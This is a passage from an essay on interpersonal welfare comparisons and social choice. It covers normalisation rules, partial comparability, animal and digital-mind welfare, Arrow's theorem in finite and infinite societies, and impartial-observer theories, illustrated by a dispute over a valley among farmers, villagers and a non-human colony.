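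In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves (2017) defends Harsanyi. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe her view, our ordinary idea of an amount of well-being is indeterminate. Someone who moves boxes in a warehouse may know which are bigger without knowing whether "twice as big" means twice the side, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. If well-being is similar, we can make the idea precise by letting utility define how large a gain is. This seems a reasonable answer to the problem of curvature, but it doesn't help with w, because it gives each person a measure of gains without relating one person's measure to another's.

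### Fixing the scales by a rule

Perhaps a rule could fix the scales using only the agents' preferences. Range normalisation sets each agent's worst option at 0 and best at 1, as in the last row of the table. It seems fair because no agent gains influence by having larger numbers. For A and B, it is equivalent to setting w at 10/4, or 2.5.

Scaling each agent's preferences from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best treats every agent as having equally much at stake, even when one has far more to lose. Suppose one option saves A from drowning and the other gives B a flavour of ice cream that B slightly prefers. The first scores 1 for A and 0 for B, and the second scores 0 for A and 1 for B, so they tie. One could avoid this by including every outcome that could happen to the agents, so that missing out on a flavour is a tiny part of B's range. The rule then assumes that the range from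 the best possible life to the worst is equally large for everyone. That may be roughly true of human beings, but it is a claim about well-being, or a moral decision about how to count it, that does not follow from the agents' preferences.

Range normalisation also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a fourth option, V, which A values at −10 and B at 0. Nobody would choose V, since it is the worst for A and no better for B than X, the worst of the original three. But adding it doubles A's range from 10 to 20, so w rises from 2.5 to 5. This gives A less influence over the choice, and the winner changes from Z to Y.

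Variance normalisation instead rescales each agent's utilities so that every agent has the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the agent's mean. If the agents' utilities are uncorrelated, each agent then contributes equally to the variation in the total. *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, 2020) defends this method as a way of giving every party an equal say. With the original three options, A's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 4.11 and B's is about 1.63, so w is about 2.52, almost the same as under the previous rule.

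Range and variance normalisation can select different options when the list gets longer. Suppose there are two more options, each worth 0 to A and 2 to B. Neither is a serious candidate, because Z is better for A and just as good for B. The agents' ranges have not changed, so range normalisation still selects Z. But most of the options are now in the middle of B's range, so B's standard deviation falls to about 1.26, while A's hardly changes. That raises w to about 3.26, and variance normalisation now selects Y. To avoid such effects, a judge must decide which options to count and how much weight to give each, for example by assigning a probability to every possible option. Those choices affect the outcome as much as w did.

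The rules can still be useful. An equal say may be a good principle for a committee, or for agents who have no other basis for comparison. But an equal say differs from equal concern for well-being, and anyone who adopts either rule has to argue that morality requires it.

### Shared psychology and lists of goods

Harsanyi replied to the sceptics that people can also base comparisons on the assumption that two people would be equally well off if their circumstances and all the psychological characteristics that affect their satisfactions were the same. He therefore supposed that a single function, reflecting general laws of psychology, relates anyone's circumstances and characteristics to how well off they are. We know little about this function, so our comparisons are often wrong, especially with people from very different backgrounds, but that doesn't make them meaningless.

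This is persuasive for human beings. Jevons's two minds would behave alike even if one felt everything a thousand times more strongly, but people have similar brains and a common ancestry, so a thousandfold difference between them would need an explanation. The evidence is indirect, like most evidence about other minds. Harsanyi admitted that it has limits. If people claim to greatly enjoy an obscure form of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may be unable to tell whether they do or are deceiving themselves. He thought such cases rarely matter in practice, but they would be the normal case with the colony, since there may be no shared ancestry or anatomy to reason from.

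Another reply is to compare goods instead of feelings. If well-being consists in goods such as health, education and freedom, an observer can often tell who has more. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explains why this doesn't solve the problem. Some goods, like dignity or the quality of one's relationships, are also hard to compare between people. The goods also need to be combined into one index, and it is unclear why the same index should apply to two people with very different aims.

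A more modest proposal is that a person who has more of every good than another person is better off. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed in 2007 that even this conflicts with letting people's own preferences determine what is better for them. Suppose there are two goods, health and freedom. Zara slightly prefers 1 unit of health and 2 of freedom, written (1, 2), to (2, 1), and Juan slightly prefers (2, 1) to (1, 2). Suppose also that adding 0.01 of each good to the less preferred option would not change either preference. Then Juan with (1.01, 2.01) is better off than Zara with (1, 2), because he has more of both goods. Zara is better off with (1, 2) than with (2.01, 1.01), because she prefers it. Zara with (2.01, 1.01) is better off than Juan with (2, 1), because she has more of both goods. Juan is better off with (2, 1) than with (1.01, 2.01), because he prefers it. It follows that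 Juan with (1.01, 2.01) is better off than Juan with (1.01, 2.01), which is impossible.

A defender of objective goods can resolve this conflict by putting the list ahead of Zara's or Juan's preferences about their own lives. This is consistent, and universalists who already think that some things are good whatever anyone wants may not mind. But to put the list ahead of the colony's preferences, the defender needs a good reason to think that it describes what is good for the colony, and not just for human beings.

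### Rough comparisons

Many practical decisions don't require an exact exchange rate between one agent's gains and another's. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. A theory on which this question has no answer is hard to take seriously. Sen proposed partial comparability, which uses a range of sets of weights on people's gains and losses instead of a single set. One option counts as better than another only if its weighted total is larger for every set in the range.

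For A and B, knowing that w lies between 2.2 and 2.8 is enough to select Z. At 2.2, the totals are 10 for X, 8.8 for Y and 10.4 for Z. At 2.8, they are 10, 11.2 and 11.6. If the judge knows only that w lies between 1.5 and 2.8, either X or Z could be best, but Z beats Y throughout the range, so the judge can rule out Y. If w could be anywhere between 1 and 5, the judge can't rank any two of the three. An exact w gives a complete utilitarian ranking, which becomes less complete as the range widens. If w could be any positive number, the judge can say only that an option better for everyone is better.

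Pivato develops a related idea for levels of well-being. In his model, a person's state includes a mind and its physical circumstances, and an incomplete ranking compares these states. The ranking must agree with each mind's own comparison of different circumstances. For any two minds, there must also be some circumstances in which the second would be clearly better off than the first is now, and others in which it would be clearly worse off.

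Pivato argues that people already make comparisons like this. Someone who chooses an education or a course of therapy is choosing between future selves with somewhat different minds, and people remember being happier or unhappier than they are now. If they can compare themselves with these other selves, they can probably also compare themselves with some other people. The comparisons get less precise as minds get less alike. In one of his models, everybody's utility has the same zero point, but the units of two minds may differ by up to a factor of c^d, where d is the psychological distance between them. If c is 1.5, the units may differ by a factor of up to 1.5 at a distance of 1, and up to almost 58 at a distance of 10.

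The gaps in such a ranking could exist because we don't know the complete ranking or because there isn't one. Pivato compares this to asking which of two distant events happened first. In classical physics there is always an answer, though it may be hard to measure. In special relativity, neither event happened before the other if they are too far apart for light to travel between them in the time available. It is hard to see what evidence could tell us which case applies to well-being, but this makes no practical difference to the judge, who can make some comparisons and not others in either case.

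Partial comparability seems to be the best answer to Robbins for human beings. A judge who thinks that similar brains make his caste theorist's factor of ten very unlikely can leave it outside the range. The remaining range is often enough to settle whether to spend money on disaster relief or fireworks. Choosing the range still takes judgement, but people can defend their choice with evidence.

### Monsters, hens and digital minds

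With unlike agents, even a factor of ten may be too small. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, which gain far more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. If B were a utility monster, w would be enormous. Under utilitarianism, everyone else would then have to give B whatever it could use, even their lives.

Nozick's utility monster is an objection to maximising totals, and it presupposes that comparisons between agents make sense. The objection doesn't arise for someone who thinks these comparisons are meaningless. Range normalisation also avoids it by giving the monster the same range as everyone else, but for the same reason it would give a snail the same range as a human being. A theory that aims to cover every agent must allow for real differences in how much agents can gain, and it then cannot easily rule out that some agent gains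 a great deal more than we do.

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in a project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, estimated the welfare ranges of several animal species. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare it can have at a time. With the human range set at 1, the project's median estimates were 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens and 0.031 for shrimp, after allowing for the chance that the animal has no feelings. The researchers assumed that welfare consists in pleasure and pain, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whichever species has them. They then looked at which behavioural and cognitive traits each species has and used several models to turn these into a number.

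The figures are very uncertain. The project's 90 per cent interval for chickens ran from 0.002 to 0.869. Matching one human's range takes about three hens at the median, 500 at the bottom of the interval and slightly more than one at the top. The method also assumes that the traits indicate how strongly an animal can feel, which nobody has been able to test directly. A pain might even be worse for an animal that cannot understand it or expect it to end.

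Even with an interval this wide, Sen's approach can sometimes determine whether a change increases total welfare. Suppose a change in farming would raise the welfare of each of 1,000 hens by a tenth of its welfare range, and lower one farmer's welfare by a tenth of his. The hens' combined gain is between 2 and 869 times the farmer's loss, so the change increases total welfare across the whole interval. With ten hens, the ratio is between 0.02 and 8.7, so total welfare could rise or fall.

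Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss methods that might give different minds a common unit. One, which Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881, counts the smallest differences in pleasure that a mind can notice and treats each as an equal amount of well-being. A more discriminating mind would then gain more from the same improvement in its circumstances. But finer discrimination may not mean greater intensity, since someone could distinguish a hundred shades of mild contentment. Another method identifies pleasure with a physical quantity such as the rate at which certain neurons fire. This would imply that the same physical change affects well-being equally in all circumstances, and a measure based on neurons can't be applied to a colony without them.

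Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), argue that engineers could create minds that resemble Nozick's monster. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. A mind that runs on computers might need little energy, copy itself quickly, live through years of experience in a day, or have stronger pleasures than any human brain can produce. They don't conclude that humanity should give such minds everything. If the minds got 99.99 per cent of resources and humans got the rest, total well-being would be almost as high as if the minds had everything, and in a very rich world humans might still live well.

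Some comparisons between agents are easier than any between two people. Suppose a mind makes an exact copy of itself and both are in the same state. It would be strange to call the question of which is better off unanswerable or meaningless. If a mind speeds up tenfold, its earlier self is a natural standard of comparison, and the main question is whether to measure its pleasures by the clock or by how long they last for the mind itself. These cases count against the view that all comparisons between minds are meaningless, but they don't settle how the digital mind compares with a farmer.

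Other differences are only apparent. Suppose a program chooses whichever action has the highest expected reward, and a programmer multiplies all its reward numbers by a thousand. The program still makes the same choices. Unless the larger numbers also produce stronger feelings, or something else of value to the program, its interests are no stronger than before, just as B's interests were no stronger after the judge multiplied B's utilities by 5.

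### Interests without feelings

Agents without feelings may have no interests. The colony could want things and choose between plans without feeling pleasure or pain. If well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, nothing is good or bad for the colony, and its weight is zero. The valley should then go to the farmers, unless someone else with feelings cares about the colony.

Not everyone accepts this. David Chalmers, in *Reality+* (2022), imagines conscious beings who have thoughts and perceptions but no pleasure, pain or emotion, and argues that their lives still matter morally. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini go further in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), arguing that on some leading theories of well-being, an artificial system could be well or badly off without being conscious. If getting what one desires is good in itself, having desires may be enough for a system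 to have well-being. Knowing and achieving things may also be enough, if knowledge and achievement are good in themselves. Critics can reply that a desire matters only because its owner would feel, or at least be aware of, something when it is satisfied or frustrated.

If the broader view is right and the colony has interests without feelings, comparing its interests with the farmers' becomes harder. For human beings, w plausibly stands for something, such as how intensely two people feel. But if the colony's wants are only tendencies to choose some things over others, its ranking of gambles may contain everything there is to know about how strong those wants are, and that ranking is the same at every value of w. If so, anyone who chooses a normalisation rule is deciding how much the colony counts, because there is no hidden quantity for the rule to estimate.

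If well-being includes knowledge or achievement, and both parties can have these goods, a rough comparison might still be possible. But if well-being consists only in satisfying preferences, the farmers' and the colony's gains have no numerical total until someone assigns one. We could not settle which theory is true even with a complete description of how the colony works, because the answer depends on what makes a life go well.

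## Ranking outcomes for all agents from their separate rankings

If nobody can compare the farmers' gains with the colony's, a judge can still find out how each side ranks the plans for the valley. Ranked ballots give the same kind of information, since they don't show how much a voter cares about the result. The judge would then need a rule that combines these rankings into one, using no other information. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule meets every condition on a short list, though each condition looks reasonable on its own.

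### A majority cycle

Suppose a village downstream also has a stake in the valley. Three plans are available: flood the valley, drain it and plant wheat, or leave it alone. The farmers want crops, the colony wants the ground as dry as possible, and the villagers fish in the stream.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Flood | Drain | Leave |
| Colony | Drain | Leave | Flood |
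| Villagers | Leave | Flood | Drain |

Each party counts as one agent with one vote. The farmers and the villagers prefer flooding the valley to draining it, the farmers and the colony prefer draining it to leaving it alone, and the colony and the villagers prefer leaving it alone to flooding it. Each party's own ranking is transitive, but the majority's ranking is cyclic, so every plan loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

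Voting in rounds would produce a winner, but the winner would depend on the order of the votes. If the first vote is between flooding and draining, flooding wins and then loses to leaving. If it is between draining and leaving, draining wins and then loses to flooding. If it is between leaving and flooding, leaving wins and then loses to draining. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of the three results, which is a problem if voting was meant to keep the judge's own preferences out of the decision.

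### Arrow's conditions

Arrow considered every possible rule for a fixed, finite set of agents and at least three options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their now usual form. *Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to give a result whatever rankings the agents have. With ties allowed, there are 13 ways to rank three options, so a rule for three agents must handle 13³, or 2,197, combinations. An ethics for every possible agent seems to need something like this condition, because we cannot know in advance what agents will value. *Social ordering* requires the result to always be a complete and transitive ranking.

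*Weak Pareto* requires the overall ranking to place one option above another if every agent prefers it. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the overall ranking of two options to depend only on how each agent ranks those two. For instance, agents' views of draining must not affect whether flooding ranks above leaving. *Nondictatorship* requires that no agent's strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else prefers. Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting satisfies all of them except social ordering.

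### How a decisive group shrinks to one agent

A common proof of Arrow's theorem relies on decisive groups. Eastaugh (2024) develops a more general form of this proof in *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*. A group is decisive if the overall ranking places one option above another whenever all the group's members prefer it, whatever everyone else prefers. By weak Pareto, the group of all agents is decisive.

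A group that prevails once against everyone else is decisive on every pair of options. Suppose a group's members prefer flooding to draining, everyone else prefers draining to flooding, and the overall ranking puts flooding above draining. By independence, it does so whenever people divide this way on those two options. Now suppose the members rank flooding first, draining second and leaving third, while everyone else ranks draining first and the other two options in any order. Flooding still ranks above draining overall, and draining ranks above leaving because everyone prefers it. By transitivity, flooding ranks above leaving, however the others rank those two. By independence, the group therefore gets its way whenever its members prefer flooding to leaving. Repeating the argument with other options extends this to every pair.

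The last step is to shrink the decisive group. Suppose the farmers and the colony are decisive together, and everyone has the rankings in the table. Both groups prefer draining to leaving, so the overall ranking does too. If the overall ranking also puts flooding above leaving, the farmers have got their way against both the colony and the villagers, so the farmers are decisive by themselves. If it doesn't, leaving ranks at least as high as flooding. Draining ranks above leaving, so it must also rank above flooding. Only the colony prefers draining to flooding, so the colony is decisive by itself.

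By the same argument, any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. The group of all agents is decisive, so if there are finitely many agents, repeating the argument leads to a single agent whose strict preferences always prevail.

### Whether a moral standpoint is a dictator

A "dictator" in Arrow's technical sense may have no power, so the existence of one does not show that an ethics for all agents must adopt one agent's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a committee of three that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and always copies whoever is sitting closest to him. Because someone else always shares his preference, he is always in the majority and therefore counts as a dictator, even though he only follows other people.

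Zelig's case works because his preferences can't differ from everyone else's. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator's preferences prevail even when everyone else disagrees, which seems objectionable. Facts about who is poor or whose rights are at stake can affect the ranking only when the dictator is indifferent. If the farmers were the dictator and came to prefer drought, the overall ranking would change to match. Someone judging from a moral standpoint is supposed to have reasons for the ranking, and those reasons wouldn't normally change every time one particular agent's tastes did.

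A universal objective ethics can also avoid having a dictator by rejecting weak Pareto. Take a standard that ranks draining first, leaving second and flooding third whatever anyone wants. It satisfies the other four conditions, and violates weak Pareto only when all the agents prefer one outcome to another and it ranks the two the other way. Arrow thought nobody could object to respecting unanimous preferences except on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". That seems too strong, since a moral theory could usually give people what they want but make exceptions when they all want something bad. The theorem is therefore mainly a problem for theories that build the moral ranking entirely from agents' rankings. A defender of fixed standards has to explain instead why those standards have authority over agents who all prefer something else.

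### Ways out and their costs

Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include the utility each agent gets from each option, and found that this avoids Arrow's impossibility result only if utilities can be compared between agents. If rescaling one agent's utilities must leave the overall ranking unchanged, a difference of 10 between two options counts for no more than a difference of 1, so only the direction of the preference can matter. If gains are comparable between agents, ranking options by total utility satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, provided that the independence condition lets the ranking of any two options depend on everyone's utilities for those two.

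The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of what is left out when a rule is based only on preferences. In one case, Peter is very rich, Paul is very poor, and a transfer would move money from Peter to Paul. In another, the transfer is the same, but Paul is rich and Peter is poor. Both men always prefer to have more money, so their preferences about the transfer are the same in both cases, and a rule based only on preferences would require approving both transfers or neither. Allowing comparisons of welfare between agents solves this problem but brings back all the difficulties of making them, though rough comparisons may often be enough.

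Another option is to drop independence. Under a Borda count, an agent's first choice among three options gets 2 points, its second gets 1 and its third gets 0. Adding up the points always gives a transitive ranking, and in the valley all three plans tie with 3 points each. But suppose two agents rank flooding first, draining second and leaving third, and a third agent ranks draining first. If the third agent puts flooding second, flooding beats draining by 5 points to 4. If it puts flooding last, they tie with 4 points each. The result changes even though no agent has changed its ranking of flooding against draining. The third agent can therefore help draining by falsely ranking flooding last.

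The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that theorists have said surprisingly little to justify independence. The condition's name also makes it sound more plausible than it is, because the information it excludes may be relevant. In the 2000 American presidential election, for example, Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and voters' opinions of him might have helped show whether they preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush as a group. Dropping independence is thus defensible for an election with a fixed list of candidates. But for an ethics that covers all agents, someone must decide which options belong on the list, as with range normalisation. A Borda count also treats one step in the farmers' ranking as equal to one step in the colony's, and the rankings don't justify that comparison between agents.

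A third possibility is to restrict the preferences the rule has to handle. From driest to wettest, the plans are drain, leave and flood. An agent's preferences are single-peaked if it has a favourite plan and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The colony and the villagers have single-peaked preferences, but the farmers do not, because they put the middle plan last. If the farmers cared only about water, they would rank flooding first, leaving second and draining third. The cycle would disappear, because leaving would beat each of the other plans by two votes to one. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of agents, majority voting always gives a ranking, with the median agent's favourite at the top.

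There is some evidence that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to this pattern. That might help a committee, but an ethics for every agent can't assume that all agents care about the same dimension. The farmers don't fit the pattern because they care more about crops than about how wet the valley is, not because they are confused.

The remaining ways to avoid Arrow's impossibility result relax the requirement that the ranking be complete and transitive. Allan Gibbard studied rules whose strict preferences are transitive but whose ties may not be. He showed that if such a rule meets Arrow's other requirements, it creates an oligarchy, a group whose unanimous preferences always prevail and whose members can each veto any strict ranking that goes against their own. If the oligarchy includes all three parties, every pair of plans for the valley ties, because whichever plan is ranked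 higher, at least one party prefers the other and can veto the ranking.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley recommends accepting partial or uncertain rankings, at least for machines that make important decisions about human lives. He mainly discusses the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems about populations of different sizes, in which several plausible principles together rank the populations in a cycle. He sets Arrow's theorem aside, partly because he thinks it depends on the need to stop agents from misreporting their preferences. But such misreporting played no part in Arrow's presentation of the theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. Eckersley's proposals also work for the cycle in the valley.

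He first considers leaving some pairs unranked, and proves that at least two steps of a cycle must then be unranked. If flooding is better than draining and draining is better than leaving, then by transitivity flooding is better than leaving, so flooding and leaving cannot be the only unranked pair.

Alternatively, one can assign probabilities to complete rankings. Suppose each party's ranking has a one-third chance of being the correct one. Then each of three comparisons has a two-thirds chance of being true: flooding is better than draining, draining is better than leaving, and leaving is better than flooding. These probabilities are consistent because no single ranking includes all three comparisons. Eckersley proves that no other probabilities would bring the largest chance of error below one-third. Every complete ranking contradicts at least one of the three comparisons, so their chances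 of being wrong add up to at least 1, and at least one of those chances must be a third or more.

None of this settles what to do with the valley. When options are unranked, Eckersley suggests doing nothing, choosing at random, asking a human supervisor or searching for a clearly better option, though he admits none of these is ideal. It is also hard to justify giving each party's ranking the same probability from the rankings alone. This looks much like giving each party one vote, even though there might be a thousand farmers and three villagers.

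### Infinitely many agents

Arrow's theorem assumes finitely many agents, but a universal ethics may have to cover infinitely many. Askell (2018) points out in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* that current measurements are consistent with a spatially infinite universe. If every sufficiently large region has at least some fixed chance of containing life, such a universe should contain infinitely many agents.

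In Arrow's proof, decisive groups shrink until only one agent is left, but an infinite group can keep shrinking forever without reaching one agent. In 1970 Peter Fishburn showed that with infinitely many agents, some rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. Two years later, Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann proved that if a rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except possibly the ban on dictators, its decisive groups form an ultrafilter.

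An ultrafilter sorts groups of agents into large and small ones. The group of all agents is large and the empty group is small. Any group that contains a large group is large, and the overlap of two large groups is large. If we divide the agents into two groups, exactly one is large. A rule can rank flooding above draining when the agents who prefer flooding form a large group. This rule never produces a cycle, because if a large group prefers flooding to draining and a large group prefers draining to leaving, their overlap is a large group that prefers flooding to leaving.

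In the simplest ultrafilter, a group is large if and only if it contains one chosen agent. This ultrafilter is called principal, and the chosen agent is a dictator. When there are finitely many agents, every ultrafilter is principal, which gives Arrow's theorem again. In a non-principal ultrafilter, no single agent forms a large group, so every finite group is small. If all but finitely many agents prefer flooding to draining, then flooding ranks above draining in the overall ranking.

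These rules satisfy nondictatorship, but they are hardly fair. If the agents are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered agents are decisive, even if all the others disagree. If we sort the agents by the last six digits of their numbers, exactly one of the million resulting groups is decisive. Kirman and Sondermann called this an "invisible dictator". Swapping the preferences of each odd-numbered agent with those of the next even-numbered agent can also reverse the result. The economist H. Reiju Mihara (1997) proved that even in infinite societies, no rule that handles a sufficiently rich range of preferences can treat all agents equally and also satisfy unanimity (Arrow's weak Pareto) and independence.

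### Rules that no program can carry out

Fishburn's rules are also hard to specify. Each relies on a non-principal ultrafilter, which classifies every group of agents as either large or small. Standard set theory cannot prove that such an ultrafilter exists without some form of the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them.

In *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, Mihara (1997) therefore considers only preferences that programs can describe. For any two options, some program must determine which agents prefer which option. An aggregation rule takes these programs as input and ranks the two options overall. Mihara proved that if a program can carry out the rule for each pair of options, and the rule satisfies unanimity and independence, then the rule has a dictator.

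Suppose that, for some program P, agent number *n* prefers flooding to draining if P is still running after *n* steps, and prefers draining otherwise. If P never stops, every agent prefers flooding, so flooding must win. If P does stop, only finitely many agents prefer flooding, so draining must win under any rule without a dictator. A program that could carry out such a rule could therefore tell whether P ever stops. No program can do that for every P, so no program can carry out the rule.

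Mihara also applies this result to finitely many people who don't know which of infinitely many situations will occur, and who rank the options separately for each one. The rule then treats each person in each situation as a separate agent. Mihara values computable rules because they give the same answer whoever applies them and leave no room for an official's personal judgement.

*Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* (Mihara 1999) describes a specific rule without a dictator, though computing it requires an imaginary device that can always tell whether the set a program describes is finite. The rule goes through a list of all the groups that a program can identify and counts a group as large if infinitely many agents belong both to it and to every group already counted as large. The result is visibly arbitrary, since whether the group of odd-numbered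 or even-numbered agents counts as large can depend on which comes first in the list.

Eastaugh measures how much mathematics such rules require. He starts with a weak set of axioms that roughly corresponds to what programs can compute. Given these axioms, Fishburn's theorem for countable societies is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension. This principle guarantees that the whole numbers meeting any condition expressible in the language of arithmetic form a set, including the set of programs that eventually stop. The result shows that one cannot prove Fishburn's theorem in general by computable methods alone. It gives no reason to doubt that the rules exist, because mathematicians routinely accept arithmetical comprehension and several well-known theorems of analysis need it.

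Some countable societies do have a computable rule without a dictator. If every question has only finitely many agents on one side, the rule can follow the other side, which has infinitely many. But this rule gives no answer when the odd-numbered agents disagree with the even-numbered ones, because both sides are infinite.

Eastaugh proves Arrow's theorem for finitely many agents within his weak axioms, and notes that a still weaker system of arithmetic is enough. If there are finitely many agents and options, there are also finitely many combinations of rankings, so every aggregation rule can in principle be written as a table in which a program looks up the answer. The theorem shows that no such table meets all of Arrow's conditions, so more computing power wouldn't help anyone find one.

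Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability*, construct a general framework that covers both Arrow's theorem and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel's theorem states roughly that if a program can generate a consistent list of axioms for arithmetic, those axioms cannot prove every arithmetical truth. Livson and Prokopenko treat an overall ranking as a code for the individual rankings behind it, much as Gödel used numbers as codes for statements about numbers. Both theorems then follow from the absence of a certain kind of expression in the framework. They also connect majority cycles to self-reference, because in a cycle each option ends up ranked above itself.

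In their framework, "computable" means that one can recover certain information about the individual rankings from the overall ranking alone. It does not mean that a program can work out the overall ranking, which is always possible in the finite case. Their result therefore gives no reason to think that the plans for the valley have a correct ranking that no procedure can find.

### Endless sequences of welfare

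Ranking outcomes is difficult when there are infinitely many generations, even if welfare is fully comparable. Suppose a number describes each generation's welfare. The total may be infinite, so an ethics needs another way to compare histories. Two natural requirements are a Pareto principle, on which a history is better if some generation is better off and none is worse off, and equal treatment, on which swapping two generations' welfare makes a history neither better nor worse. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no assignment of real numbers to histories satisfies both, if better histories must get higher numbers and equally good ones equal numbers. This holds even if there are only two levels of welfare, good and bad.

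The proof works like the one about the colony's lexicographic values. Each generation gets a different fraction between 0 and 1, and every such fraction is used. For each real number *p* between 0 and 1, there is a history in which generations with fractions below *p* have good lives and the rest have bad lives. Improving one of the badly off generations makes this history better, so there is an interval between the numbers for the original and improved histories.

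For any larger real number *q*, infinitely many more generations have good lives in its history than in the history for *p*. If the generation improved in the history for *p* is still badly off in the history for *q*, we can swap its welfare with that of one of these additional generations. Equal treatment implies that the swap makes no difference to how good the history is. After any swap, no generation is worse off than in the improved history for *p*, and infinitely many are better off, so the whole interval for *q* lies above the interval for *p*. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own separate interval. As with the colony's levels of dryness, there are too many intervals for each to contain a different fraction, so the numbers assigned to the histories cannot exist.

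Lars-Gunnar Svensson used the axiom of choice to prove in 1980 that a complete ranking of histories can satisfy both principles if it need not be representable by real numbers. But William Zame showed in 2007 that nobody can explicitly describe one, and Luc Lauwers showed in 2010 that any such ranking would yield a set that mathematicians cannot construct without a strong form of the axiom of choice. If one of these rankings were the true moral ranking of histories, no one could state it. Economists usually avoid the problem by giving less weight to later generations, but this abandons equal treatment and Sidgwick's view that a good does not matter less because it comes later.

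Askell considers agents instead of generations and reaches a conclusion that is harder to avoid. She makes four assumptions. First, "at least as good as" is transitive. Second, one world is better than another if it contains the same agents, some of them are better off and none is worse off. Third, we can change which agents occupy the places in two worlds without changing anything else about the worlds. Fourth, two pairs of worlds compare in the same way if they differ only in which agents they contain.

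Suppose that everywhere in world A nine out of ten agents are happy, while everywhere in world B only one in ten is. The worlds have no agents in common, and each has infinitely many happy and infinitely many unhappy agents. Suppose also that A is at least as good as B. World C looks exactly like A but contains B's agents. B's happy agents can fill all the happy places in C, with some left over for the unhappy places. So some of B's agents are worse off in C than in B and none is better off, which makes B better than C.

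Similarly, imagine a world D that looks exactly like B but contains A's agents. We can put all of A's happy agents in happy places and still have room there for some of its unhappy agents, so D is better than A. If A is at least as good as B, then C must be at least as good as D, because C and D look exactly like A and B respectively. But then A is at least as good as B, which is better than C, which is at least as good as D, which is better than A. That would make A better than itself, so A is not at least as good as B. A similar argument shows that B is not at least as good as A either, so the two worlds are incomparable, even though happy agents are far more common in A.

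This argument requires infinitely many agents at each level of welfare, so it doesn't apply to a choice that affects only finitely many. But nobody can be sure that a choice's effects will be so limited. Askell argues that giving up any of her four assumptions would be highly undesirable, but that accepting so much incomparability also leads to serious puzzles about which acts are permissible. She thinks these puzzles arise for both consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories.

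## The impartial observer and the preferences it needs

If no acceptable rule produces a verdict on the valley from the parties' own rankings, one could ask how a perfectly fair judge would rank the plans. Philosophers have described imaginary judges who know more than any real person and have no stake in the result. Some hold that such a judge's reactions determine what is right, which would make the judge's point of view a privileged standpoint, one whose verdicts have authority over those of all others. The descriptions differ in what the judge knows, what it lacks and what leads it to prefer one outcome to another.

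### Spectators, observers and an archangel

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith imagines a European who would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger tomorrow, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had destroyed China. Smith asks why this man would still refuse to sacrifice all those lives to save his finger, and answers that people learn to look at their own conduct as an impartial spectator would. The spectator has ordinary human sentiments and knows everyone's circumstances and motives, but has no personal stake. It judges through sympathy, by which Smith means imagining oneself in another's situation and coming to feel something of what that person feels.

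In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth used an observer of this kind to define moral rightness. On his definition, to call an act right is, roughly, to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly at once. Firth excluded moral facts because including them would make the definition circular. The observer is also consistent and has no interests or emotions directed at particular people or things. Its psychology is otherwise normal, and its reactions must come from that psychology.

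R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) describes an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. In one of Hare's examples, a driver wants to move a bicycle to make room for his car, and the bicycle's owner mildly prefers that it stay where it is. Hare held that if the driver fully knows what it is like to have the owner's preference, he will come to prefer, just as strongly, that the bicycle should stay if he were in the owner's place. The archangel starts with no favourites, acquires the preferences of everyone affected by understanding them in this way, and weighs them as if they were all its own.

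### Two veils of ignorance

Harsanyi and Rawls make their judges impartial by withholding information from them. Harsanyi's observer chooses between societies out of self-interest, believing it has an equal chance of being any member of the one it chooses. It knows each member's circumstances and tastes, and being member A would mean having A's tastes as well as A's income. If the observer satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it chooses the society with the highest expected utility. In a society of *n* members, each life has a probability of 1/*n*, so the expected utility is the average of the utilities the observer assigns to the members' lives.

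The veil of ignorance doesn't determine the exchange rate between two agents' utilities. In the earlier example of agents A and B, any of the three options could have the highest total, depending on w, the weight on B's utilities. An observer with an equal chance of being A or B halves each total, which doesn't change the ranking of the options. The observer still needs a value for w, which can come only from its own view of how being A compares with being B. Observers with different views may choose different options, even though they are equally ignorant of who they will be.

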